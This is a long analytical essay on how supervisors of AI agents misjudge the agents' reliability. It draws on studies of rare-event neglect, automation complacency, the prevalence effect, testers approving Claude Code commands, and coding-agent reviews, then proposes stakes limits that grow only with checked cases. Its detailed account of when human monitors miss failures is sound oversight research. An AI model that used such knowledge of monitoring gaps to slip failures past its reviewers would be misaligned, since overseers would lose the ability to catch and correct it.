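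Barron and Erev's participants made hundreds of choices and Kahneman and Tversky's made one, which might have explained the difference. Hertwig and colleagues therefore gave 100 students in Haifa a single choice per problem. Half of them read the odds. The other half could first click each button as often as they liked, at no cost, and then chose one button for real money. In four of the six problems, the students chose between a gamble and a sure amount:

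| Gamble | Sure alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

In every row, the students who sampled acted as if the less likely outcome mattered less. When the rare outcome was a large loss, sampling doubled the share of students who took the risk. Only 25 students in each group answered each problem, but the average gap between the groups was 36 percentage points across the six problems, and five of the six gaps were statistically significant.

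### Why rare failures drop out of view

Part of the explanation is that people look at too few cases. The students in Haifa clicked a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. In a small sample, a rare event usually turns up less often than its probability implies, because many samples contain none and a few contain far more than expected. Among the students who sampled, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than expected.

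A supervisor who judges an agent by its last 20 cases has the same problem. The chance that those cases contain no failure is (1 − p)^20:

| Failure rate, p | Chance of no failure in the last 20 cases | Cases needed for an even chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | About 6,900 |

Most supervisors who remember only 20 cases could not tell the first agent from the third. Suppose 100 of them each judge an agent that fails 1% of the time. About 82 see a perfect record. The other 18 see at least one failure in 20, which suggests a rate at least five times too high. The 100 estimates average out to the true rate of 1%, although no single supervisor's estimate is 1%. If the agent fails 0.1% of the time, 98 supervisors see no failures and two see a rate at least 50 times too high. Judging from 20 cases therefore makes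 most supervisors too confident and a few far too alarmed. These figures assume that supervisors notice every failure, which becomes less likely as failures get rarer.

People may also give recent cases more weight than old ones, which would shrink the effective sample even for someone who has watched an agent for years. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws in half, the later draws predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier draws 59%. But Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, found that this recency effect depended on whether participants could decide when to stop sampling. Someone who stops on seeing a convincing outcome will have convincing outcomes at the end of the sample, so the last draws may predict the choice even if memory of the earlier ones hasn't faded.

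A third possibility is that people recall similar cases instead of recent ones. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a "wavy" pattern in experiments with people. After a rare event, their sensitivity to it falls to a low about three trials later, rises to a peak 12 to 15 trials after the event, and then falls again. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev, who reported the pattern in 2015, suggested that people think back to earlier moments when the recent sequence looked the same and expect whatever came next. Since rare events seldom follow each other closely in these experiments, someone who has just seen one remembers few cases in which another soon followed. Relying on such memories would mislead people about an AI agent whose failures come in clusters, because they would relax just when another failure was most likely.

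### How much of the effect is sampling error

Fox and Hadar (2006) argued in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* that nearly all of the effect in Hertwig and colleagues' data came from sampling error. A student who never saw the 32-point loss was choosing sensibly on the evidence available. When Fox and Hadar replaced the true odds with the frequencies each student had actually seen, prospect theory fitted most choices about as well as it fitted choices from descriptions. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, whose probability estimates very closely matched the frequencies they had seen.

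*Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* adds that the two groups differ in what they know as well as how they learned it. Students who read the odds know every possible outcome, but students who sample can never be sure they have seen them all.

Later experiments found that people who learn the odds from experience still choose differently from people who read them, even when sampling error is removed. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) had some of their 121 participants draw every ball from two boxes of 100, so they saw the exact odds. They could keep a tally, and most did. Only 38% then chose the box with the small chance of a large prize, compared with 56% of those who read the odds. Because the rare event was a gain, this result provides little direct evidence about rare losses. Barron and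 Ursino also went back to six of the 2003 problems and kept only the participants who had seen the rare outcome about as often as expected. Choices changed significantly in two problems, but the majority choice stayed the same in both.

Wulff and colleagues' meta-analysis covers more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but it persisted when sampling error was almost absent, and its size depended on the type of problem. This seems the best summary of the dispute. A longer or pooled record corrects sampling error, but it may not be enough if people still give rare failures too little weight after seeing them at their true frequency.

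The "rare" outcomes in these experiments mostly had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%. The psychological part of the effect may differ in size when the probability is 1 in 10,000. The sampling part would be worse, because almost no individual supervisor will see enough cases to encounter a failure that rare.

### Estimating a high risk and taking it anyway

People's estimates of how likely a failure is may not predict how they will act. Barron and Yechiam had 24 students choose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which is the same average loss. The screen showed the results of both options, so the students saw the large loss whenever it came up. In the second half, they also estimated its chance before each round. Their estimates averaged 27%, though they had seen it in about 16% of rounds. At 27%, the gamble's average loss would have been 5.4 points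 a round, more than the sure loss of 3, yet they took it 80% of the time.

The students also chose more cautiously right after a large loss, even though they thought another one was less likely. Over the whole experiment, they made risky choices 56% of the time immediately after a large loss and 77% of the time otherwise. They put the chance of another loss at 18% just after one, compared with 28% otherwise. Barron and Yechiam found a similar pattern in a field study of responses to suicide bombings, where people behaved more cautiously straight after an attack but believed that the risk had fallen.

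A retailer that asks its reviewers how often the agent fails could therefore get worried answers from people who approve almost every claim. How long reviewers spend on each claim and how often they open the supporting documents would be better evidence of how seriously they take the risk.

### Trust during and after a failure

Unlike the button experiments, *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) gave people something to supervise. Forty drivers used a simulated automated car that let them watch YouTube but left them responsible for safety. Each made three motorway drives of about 15 minutes. The first was sunny and uneventful. The second combined heavy rain, poor visibility, slight swerves and a threat to withhold half the driver's pay for poor performance. In the third, the car twice swerved hard towards the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the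 drive.

Drivers trusted the automation less and relied on it less when the risk was higher. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.7 in the calm drive and 3.8 in the risky one. Drivers took over manually 1.3 times in the calm drive and 3.3 times in the risky one, and the share of time they spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%. They did not simply become complacent, though all had little or no experience of automated driving. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people rely less on automation when more is at risk.

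The drivers could see and feel the added danger. The experiment did not test higher stakes on their own, so we can't tell from it whether the threatened loss of pay would have made anyone more watchful in good weather. When a retailer raises an agent's refund limit from $50 to $500, the claims on the reviewer's screen look much the same as before. Reviewers may need a deliberate signal that a mistake can now cost ten times as much.

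When the car swerved, drivers' trust immediately fell by about a third on average. Among drivers who had the early failures, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second one ended, and it recovered fully during the drive. Drivers' monitoring also rose and then returned to about its starting level. Ebinger and colleagues treat this as good calibration, since drivers responded to how the car was behaving. But nobody had repaired the car or explained the swerves, and some ten minutes of normal driving is weak evidence that such a fault has gone. Refund managers who relax after a week without failures would be making the same inference.

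Researchers have disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more. One earlier study of automation outside driving found that late failures were worse, and another found that early ones were. Ebinger and colleagues attribute the conflict to how trust was measured. The first study asked about trust after the session, when a late failure was still fresh. The second added up ratings during the session, so an early failure had more time to lower the total. Ebinger and colleagues instead measured how much trust fell from just before the failure to just after it. The drop averaged 31% for early failures and 35% for late ones.

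That difference was not statistically significant, but with 20 drivers in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Given the reported spread, the true effect of a late failure could be anywhere from about 12 percentage points smaller to 19 points larger. The late failure also came only later in the same quarter of an hour, so the experiment does not show how people respond when a system first fails after a year of good service.

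### Giving up a better system

People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a system that fails less often than its replacement. Suppose the retailer's own clerks get 1 refund claim in 500 wrong, while the agent gets 1 in 10,000 wrong. If the managers drop the agent after one bad $500 payout, they go from one wrong decision every ten days to two a day. The clerks' mistakes may attract less attention because they are routine.

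*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and to judge it more harshly than a human adviser. But Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, note that other studies have found that people favour algorithms over human judgment. So people do not consistently forgive or punish automated mistakes.

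People who give up a system also stop getting evidence that could correct their decision. Psychologists call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Fujikawa repeated Barron and Erev's first problem with 42 students in Kyoto, who saw only the results of the button they had pressed. They took the better-paying gamble in 48% of choices, compared with 63% in the original study. At least six students took it in fewer than 2% of their 400 rounds. Fujikawa concluded that avoiding the gamble after bad outcomes mattered about as much as neglecting rare outcomes, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

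This weakens any claim that people always take rare failures too lightly. As Fujikawa notes, the clearest evidence of neglect comes from experiments in which people keep seeing the results of both options. A supervisor who keeps using an agent may become overconfident in it, while one who drops it after an early failure may never learn that it was reliable. A retailer that stops relying on an agent could still have it decide claims without paying them, and compare its decisions with the clerks' to see whether it is reliable.

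In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 participants chose uncrewed vehicles for simulated missions with help from an automated adviser that was reliable 65% or 90% of the time. People with the less reliable adviser rejected good advice more often, while people with the more reliable one accepted bad advice more often. Showing in more detail how the adviser had reached its scores removed the extra rejections but did not reduce the extra acceptance of bad advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check a reliable adviser less. If so, they may not read an explanation that would expose a mistake.

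### Evidence from AI systems

The research on lotteries and vehicles suggests what users of AI models might do, but there is little direct evidence. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. Failures on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones.

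Bids fell less than the failure rates would justify. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents in the three groups. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so they may reasonably have expected less success. But even a benchmark starting at 27 cents should fall by 12 cents across the groups, twice the actual drop. People in this experiment underreacted to AI errors, although they had only watched the errors and lost nothing from them.

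*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, provides only weak evidence of algorithm aversion. After the AI had made an obvious mistake, participants revised their view on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Adjusting for differences between participants, rounds and starting beliefs reduced the gap to 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. However, a measure of how far people moved towards the AI's answer still showed a small drop.

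In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of ways an agent carrying out a whole task can depart from what its user expected. Without prompting, users often failed to recall the range of failures they had met, but the descriptions helped them remember. A supervisor who judges an agent from memory may therefore leave out failures that were visible at the time. Users also thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice, though this was their opinion rather than a test of what they noticed. If they are right, the failures people know about will tend to be the milder ones, and a supervisor who relies on experience could underestimate both how often failures happen and how serious they are.

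## How often reviewers catch failures that have become rare

The example in the first part assumed that the reviewers' catch rate d fell from 0.9 to 0.5 when the refund agent improved. Psychologists have measured how real catch rates change, first with flight simulators, radar screens and medical images, and in 2026 with coding agents. Most of these experiments found that people catch a smaller share of failures when a system is reliable or failures are rare, but the size of the drop varied widely and some experiments found no drop.

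There are at least three reasons why a refund reviewer might start missing more failures. After weeks of correct decisions, the reviewer may skim the claims and stop opening receipts. The reviewer may read as carefully as ever but want stronger evidence before objecting, because most earlier suspicions came to nothing. Or the reviewer may simply be tired. Each leaves a different sign in the retailer's review log:

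| Cause | Sign in the log |
|---|---|
| Less looking | Less time per claim and fewer documents opened |
| A stricter threshold for reporting an error | Fewer false alarms as well as fewer catches, with no fall in time per claim |
| Fatigue | A catch rate that falls during a shift and recovers after rest, however often the agent fails |

### Monitoring a reliable system while doing other work

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults three tasks in a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system watched four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. The gauges drifted 16 times every ten minutes. Whenever the automatic system missed a drift, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

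For one group, the system caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, 14 of 16 for some people and 9 of 16 for others. For a second group, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did all the monitoring themselves. From the second block onwards, the people with the changing system caught significantly more of the malfunctions it missed, and after the fourth block they caught over 80% of them. Detection stayed low among the people with the constant system. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used the changing system still did better.

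The experimenters had predicted this, reasoning that people form an early view of a device that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it. But the result does not fit the retailer's situation perfectly. Among people with a constant system, those whose system missed seven malfunctions per block monitored it no better than those whose system missed two. Monitoring was therefore poor when the system's reliability stayed constant, whether failures were common or less common. With so few participants, that comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Even the better system also missed one malfunction in eight.

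*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. After about 20 minutes, participants who had other tasks besides watching the gauges were much worse at detecting failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently and the system's reliability made no difference.

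This suggests that people miss failures largely because they turn their attention to other work. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) reach the same view in their summary of the research in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. They cite an eye-tracking study in which operators who missed automation errors had looked at the automated display less than operators who caught them. They add that shifting attention to other work may be rational when the automation is very reliable. A refund reviewer who also answers customer complaints would have to choose where to direct their attention many times a day.

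Later experiments used systems that failed less often. In an experiment Molloy and Parasuraman reported in 1996, the automation failed only once, either early or late in a half-hour session. People were less likely to notice the late failure. By then they had seen the automation work without failing for longer, but they had also been working for longer, so either complacency or fatigue could explain the difference.

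Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while they watched a display for failures. Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), describes an experiment with a single failure in three sessions. Bailey found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that people monitored highly reliable systems less and less well as they gained experience. More demanding displays impaired monitoring further. People who trusted the automation more also monitored it less well, although the correlation does not show which came first.

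*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Studies in which reliability made little difference

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) found that students with an automatic alert were about as good at catching what it missed as students without one. In their experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration, 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had an alert that flagged 22 of the 24 such pairs. They caught 35 of the 40 pairs it missed (two for each of the 20 students), while the students without an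 alert caught 36 of 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the students with the alert to become complacent and overlook the pairs it missed.

The students with the alert took twice as long to find the first pair the alert missed (28 seconds compared with 14), so they may have been searching less actively then. For the second pair, near the end, they took 26 seconds and the unaided students took 24. Both groups caught every early pair, but in the last half-hour the aided students caught only 15 of 20 and the unaided students 16 of 20. Both groups reported feeling more tired and much more bored. Fatigue explains this drop better than complacency does, because the catch rate fell by about the same amount with and without the alert.

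With 20 students in each group, the estimate is rough. The alert's true effect on the catch rate at the end of the session could have been anywhere from a drop of about 31 percentage points to a gain of 21. The students also had no other work to do, and Thackray and Touchstone had told those with the alert that backing it up was an important part of their job, whereas participants in the 1992 flight simulation had instructions to focus on their manual tasks. The two results are therefore compatible, since monitoring held up when it was a person's whole job. Thackray and Touchstone warned that their short experiment could not show how controllers would behave with automation that hardly ever fails.

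A reviewer's mind can also wander while their eyes stay on the screen. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose a colliding path in 40% of trials on one day and 7% on another. About every two minutes, participants reported where their attention had been. They trusted the better autopilot more, but their minds did not wander more often with it. Thoughts unrelated to the task became more common with time instead, rising from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

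Participants caught about 92% of the reliable autopilot's five errors and 87% of the poor autopilot's 27. (The paper swaps the labels on these counts, listing 23 catches for the autopilot that made only five errors.) The errors were easy to spot because an orange circle appeared around an obstacle when a collision was near, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtle failures. Gouraud and colleagues also note that the sessions, which lasted under an hour, may have been too short for complacency to develop, since professional operators often supervise the same system for thousands of hours.

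Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British rail signallers who had worked for at least five years with a system that sets train routes automatically. For 90 minutes, an observer recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds. On average, they spent 48% of the time only watching their screens, with a range of 16% to 73%. This share varied a lot even between people who handled nearly the same traffic at the same workstation. None of them went five minutes without attending to the signalling.

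Signallers who seldom overrode the system tended to say they understood it better than those who overrode it more often. The two groups differed much less in their opinions of its reliability and competence, with a significant difference on only one of six questions. Signallers who found the system easy to understand also spent more time on things other than signalling, so a better understanding may lead people to monitor less. Those who monitored most and those who monitored least did not differ in how much they trusted the system.

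Reliability may still affect monitoring. All the signallers used the same system, so its reliability hardly varied, and the study compared only their opinions of it. Balfe and colleagues also compared groups of only five to eight people on 19 statements for each of three activities. Nine of those 57 comparisons were significant, when about three would be expected to be by chance. The study did not measure missed failures, so it cannot show whether the signallers who watched less also caught fewer failures.

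### The prevalence effect

Refund reviewers examine one claim after another and decide when to move on, as radiologists and baggage screeners do with images. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for brief signals. An X-ray stays on the screen for as long as radiologists want, so if they miss a tumour, it isn't because the image disappeared too soon.

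People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as a screener searches luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

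Expert radiologists also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service, spread over nine months so that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to a news summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Differences between the images cannot explain that gap, but the setting may explain some of it, because the later session was an experiment and no patient was waiting for a result.

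How often refund reviewers catch a type of failure may depend on how common that type is, as well as on the overall failure rate. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the rarest ones, a set of 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This may be partly because players had little practice at recognising the rarest items. Reviewers who see a pricing mistake every week and a forged receipt once a year may likewise have a good overall catch rate and still miss most forgeries.

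### Less looking or a stricter threshold

Eye-tracking studies show that some misses come from incomplete searches. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that radiologists reading mammograms never looked directly at the area around the cancer in more than a third of the cases they missed. In the other missed cases, up to two-thirds of the total, they looked at the area and still reported nothing. In laboratory searches for rare targets, most misses happen because people stop searching before they reach the target.

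A stricter threshold could explain some of those misses, and it can be a sensible response to a lower failure rate. Suppose that querying a correct refund wastes $5 of staff time, while missing a wrong one costs L. A reviewer notices something odd, such as a mismatched date on a receipt, that is r times as common among wrong decisions as among correct ones. Querying the refund is worthwhile if

r × p/(1 − p) × L > $5

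When p is 1 in 1,000 and L is $50, an oddity is worth a query only if r is above about 100. When p falls to 1 in 10,000, that threshold rises to about 1,000, so the reviewer should let through many oddities that were previously worth a query. If L then rises to $500, the threshold should return to about 100.

The threshold can have a large effect on the catch rate. Suppose that the reviewer's suspicion varies from claim to claim along a bell curve, and that the curve for wrong decisions is centred four standard deviations above the curve for correct ones:

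| Threshold for r | Wrong decisions caught | Correct decisions queried |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | About 8 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 61% | About 1 in 10,000 |

The reviewer reads every claim with the same care in both rows. If managers raise the refund limit to $500 without telling the reviewers, the reviewers may keep using the stricter threshold, which made sense only for $50 claims.

Experiments on visual search suggest that people's thresholds do shift. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses. Making people respond more slowly did not help, though it should have if haste were the main problem. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms, as a looser threshold would.

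Haste explains some misses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people responded faster when targets were rare, and they missed many of them. Often they knew they had seen a target but had already given the usual answer. They could catch these mistakes when allowed to correct their last response. A refund reviewer may likewise notice a mistake just after clicking "approve", but this helps only if someone can still stop the payment.

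### Approving an agent's commands

The experiment that Anthropic cited in favour of its automated check measured how well 1,053 paid professional testers supervised Claude Code. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it concerned. Claude Code asked them to approve its commands one at a time. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

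Reviewers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A drop of that size would make the observed interval between dangerous commands 3.4 times as long, even if the agent proposed them just as often. The automated check did equally well on the same commands at all stages, so the later ones were probably no harder to recognise.

The overall figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The decline is less certain because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster than the others from the start, and Anthropic does not report how many testers got that far.

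The decline also has no single obvious cause, because by the fiftieth request testers had seen a longer run of harmless commands and were probably more tired. Records of how long they spent on each request and how often they refused harmless ones would have helped to separate these causes.

It is hard to know how far these rates apply to developers at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and less reason to be careful. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and a dangerous command in real work may be less obvious than a planted one. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

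### Finding silent defects in an agent's code

People may do better when they review finished work than when they approve single commands. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version of the code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. Participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent, and they knew the checks covered only basic functions.

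Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), excluding one task that had no usable result. In 65 tasks, they did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those they only took a generic step, such as rerunning the example provided. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's total. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, but many other tests would not have. In five tasks, participants produced output that revealed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

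Effort alone did not determine the catch rate. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect. Skill seemed to help. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants were also poor judges of their own checking, rating their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect.

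Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more alert. Participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This could mean that a failure makes people check more carefully and that a single success undoes the effect.

The evidence for this is thin, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six. Even if the tasks were independent, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 29% to 71% for the first group and from almost zero to 41% for the second. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%, though the gap remained after an adjustment for this. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the two groups contain 13 catches but the reported 40% catch rate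 after a visible failure implies 14. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

Alertness wearing off would also not explain a catch rate as low as 9%. Participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round of three tasks, so if their alertness had only worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about that level. The 39% is an imperfect baseline, because half of those tasks were in the second round, after participants had already seen a visible failure in the first.

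The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, so fatigue was probably not the main problem in this study. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions performed. They were no more likely to make extra checks afterwards, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Some of the gain may also have come from practice.

Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts in this experiment contained a defect, so participants had good reason to expect mistakes, yet they still missed most of the silent ones. Reviewers of the improved refund agent would see far longer stretches without a failure than participants did in either coding experiment.

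## Limiting the stakes to what the record supports

A clean record may only mean that reviewers are missing failures, so managers can decide in advance how much checking each increase in the stakes requires.

### A limit that grows with checked cases

The retailer first chooses a tolerable expected loss per case, B. It then keeps the stakes L at or below B divided by the upper bound on the failure rate p. After n checked cases with no visible failure, that bound is 3/(nd), so the rule is

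L ≤ B × n × d / 3

The limit rises in proportion to the number of checked clean cases. Cases that nobody checks do not raise it.

If the retailer sets B at five cents, the original refund agent's expected loss per case before review, one clean month supports these limits:

| Review | Catch rate, d | Checked cases, n | Bound on p | Limit on L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 claims a day | 0.9 | 30,000 | 1 in 9,000 | $450 |
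| All 1,000 claims a day | 0.5 | 30,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $250 |
| 50 claims a day | 0.9 | 1,500 | 1 in 450 | $22.50 |
| 50 claims a day | 0.5 | 1,500 | 1 in 250 | $12.50 |

The last row describes the managers who cut reviews to 50 a day and then let the agent settle $500 claims. Their record did not support even the $50 claims the agent already handled. A full year of 50 reviews a day with no failures found would have raised the limit to only about $152.

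The rule is stricter than an expected-loss calculation requires. With a uniform prior, the average estimate of p after a long clean record is about a third of the upper bound, so using the average would allow stakes about three times as high. The margin protects the retailer if the agent is worse than its record suggests or the reviewers are worse than assumed. A retailer that finds the limit too low can raise B, but someone must then put in writing how much the firm is prepared to lose.

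### What happens when stakes keep growing

The following calculation is illustrative and is not based on data. It assumes that failures occur at random at a constant rate of r per day, that someone notices each one immediately, and that managers then return the stakes to their starting level.

Suppose first that the stakes start at zero after each failure and rise by $1 a day. An agent that fails every ten days on average loses about $10 per failure, while one that fails every 100 days loses about $100. Both lose an average of $1 a day. In general, if stakes rise by a dollars a day and the agent fails r times a day on average, the average loss per failure is a/r. The average daily loss is therefore a dollars, whatever r is. The retailer has used the whole improvement in reliability to give the agent bigger claims. That may be worthwhile if the agent saves more work on those claims, but it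 does not reduce the retailer's losses.

The stakes limit has the same property, with checked cases in place of days. Suppose every claim is as large as the limit allows and the limit returns to zero after each visible failure. Reviewers find a failure about once every 1/(pd) checked cases, so that is the average length of the clean record, and the limit averages B/(3p). The average loss per case is p times that limit, or B/3, however reliable the agent is. The catch rate also cancels out, provided the retailer has measured it correctly. If reviewers catch only a third of the share of failures that the retailer assumes, the average loss rises to B.

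Stakes grow exponentially if managers raise them by a percentage, for example by doubling the limit after every clean quarter. Let the stakes start at L₀ and grow at rate g, so that after t days they are L₀ × e^(gt). They reach an amount x after ln(x/L₀)/g days, and the chance of going that long without a failure is e^(−rt). Combining the two gives

P(loss at failure > x) = (L₀/x)^(r/g)

This is a power law with exponent r/g. When r is greater than g, the average loss per failure is L₀ × r/(r − g), and the average loss per day is

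L₀ × r²/(r − g)

The average daily loss is lowest at r = 2g. If the agent becomes more reliable than that, the loss rises, because the extra growth in the stakes outweighs the drop in failures. If r is at or below g, the average daily loss is infinite.

In the table, stakes start at $50 and grow 1% a day, doubling about every 69 days. The agent decides 1,000 claims a day.

| Days between failures | Failure rate, p | Average daily loss, no cap | With a $50,000 cap | With a $500 cap |
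|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | $5.56 | $5.56 | $5.56 |
| 50 | 1 in 50,000 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.90 |
| 80 | 1 in 80,000 | $3.13 | $2.68 | $1.72 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Infinite | $3.95 | $1.65 |
| 500 | 1 in 500,000 | Infinite | $31.37 | $0.76 |

No retailer can lose an infinite sum, but an infinite average means that rare, enormous losses dominate, so past losses are no guide to future ones. In the 100-day row, half of all failures cost $100 or less, 1 in 100 costs more than $5,000, and 1 in 10,000 costs more than $500,000. After ten failures, there is a 90% chance that none has cost the retailer more than $5,000.

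Silent failures make this worse because managers reset the stakes only after a failure they know about. Under the light review described earlier, the agent failed every ten days but reviewers noticed one only every 400 days. The stakes would then grow faster than visible failures could reset them, so the average loss would be infinite even for the agent in the first row.

With a cap of C dollars, the average daily loss cannot exceed r × C, so it must eventually fall as the agent improves. Under the $500 cap, every improvement in the table reduces losses. The $50,000 cap keeps the average finite, but the daily loss still rises about sixteenfold between the second row and the last. A cap therefore has to be fairly close to the stakes that the record supports.

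### Staged deployment and the confidence horizon

Developers of self-driving vehicles also use a clean record to justify more exposure. They start with a few vehicles and add more as safe driving accumulates. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much confidence safe operation at each stage can provide in the safety of the next. It defines a *confidence horizon* as the amount of future operation for which the chance of avoiding any mishap stays above a chosen level, such as 95%.

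The calculation starts with a prior probability P that the system has no dangerous fault and so can never cause a mishap. It assumes as little as possible about how often a faulty system would fail, using whichever rate gives the worst prediction. A very high rate would probably have caused a mishap already, and a very low one would hardly matter, so the worst rate lies in between. With P at 0.9 and a horizon five times as long as past operation, the worst rate would have had about a 31% chance of producing a mishap by now. The chance of no mishap over that horizon is then 94%.

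For 95% confidence, Bishop and colleagues give these figures:

| Horizon, as a multiple of past clean operation | Prior probability that the system cannot fail |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the lower rows, the developer had most of its confidence before the vehicle drove anywhere. To justify a horizon 100 times as long as the record, it must start almost as confident as it hopes to end up. The record adds more to that confidence in the middle rows, where a developer that starts 82% confident that the system is faultless becomes 95% confident that it will run for as long again without failing.

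The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. In one example, a developer runs five vehicles for 24 months without a mishap. A horizon of five times that operation would cover the same five vehicles for another ten years. If ten new vehicles join every month, the horizon shrinks to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. A retailer faces the same problem if it keeps the refund limit at $50 but gives the agent ten times as many claims. A horizon that would have lasted 500 days at the old volume then lasts 50.

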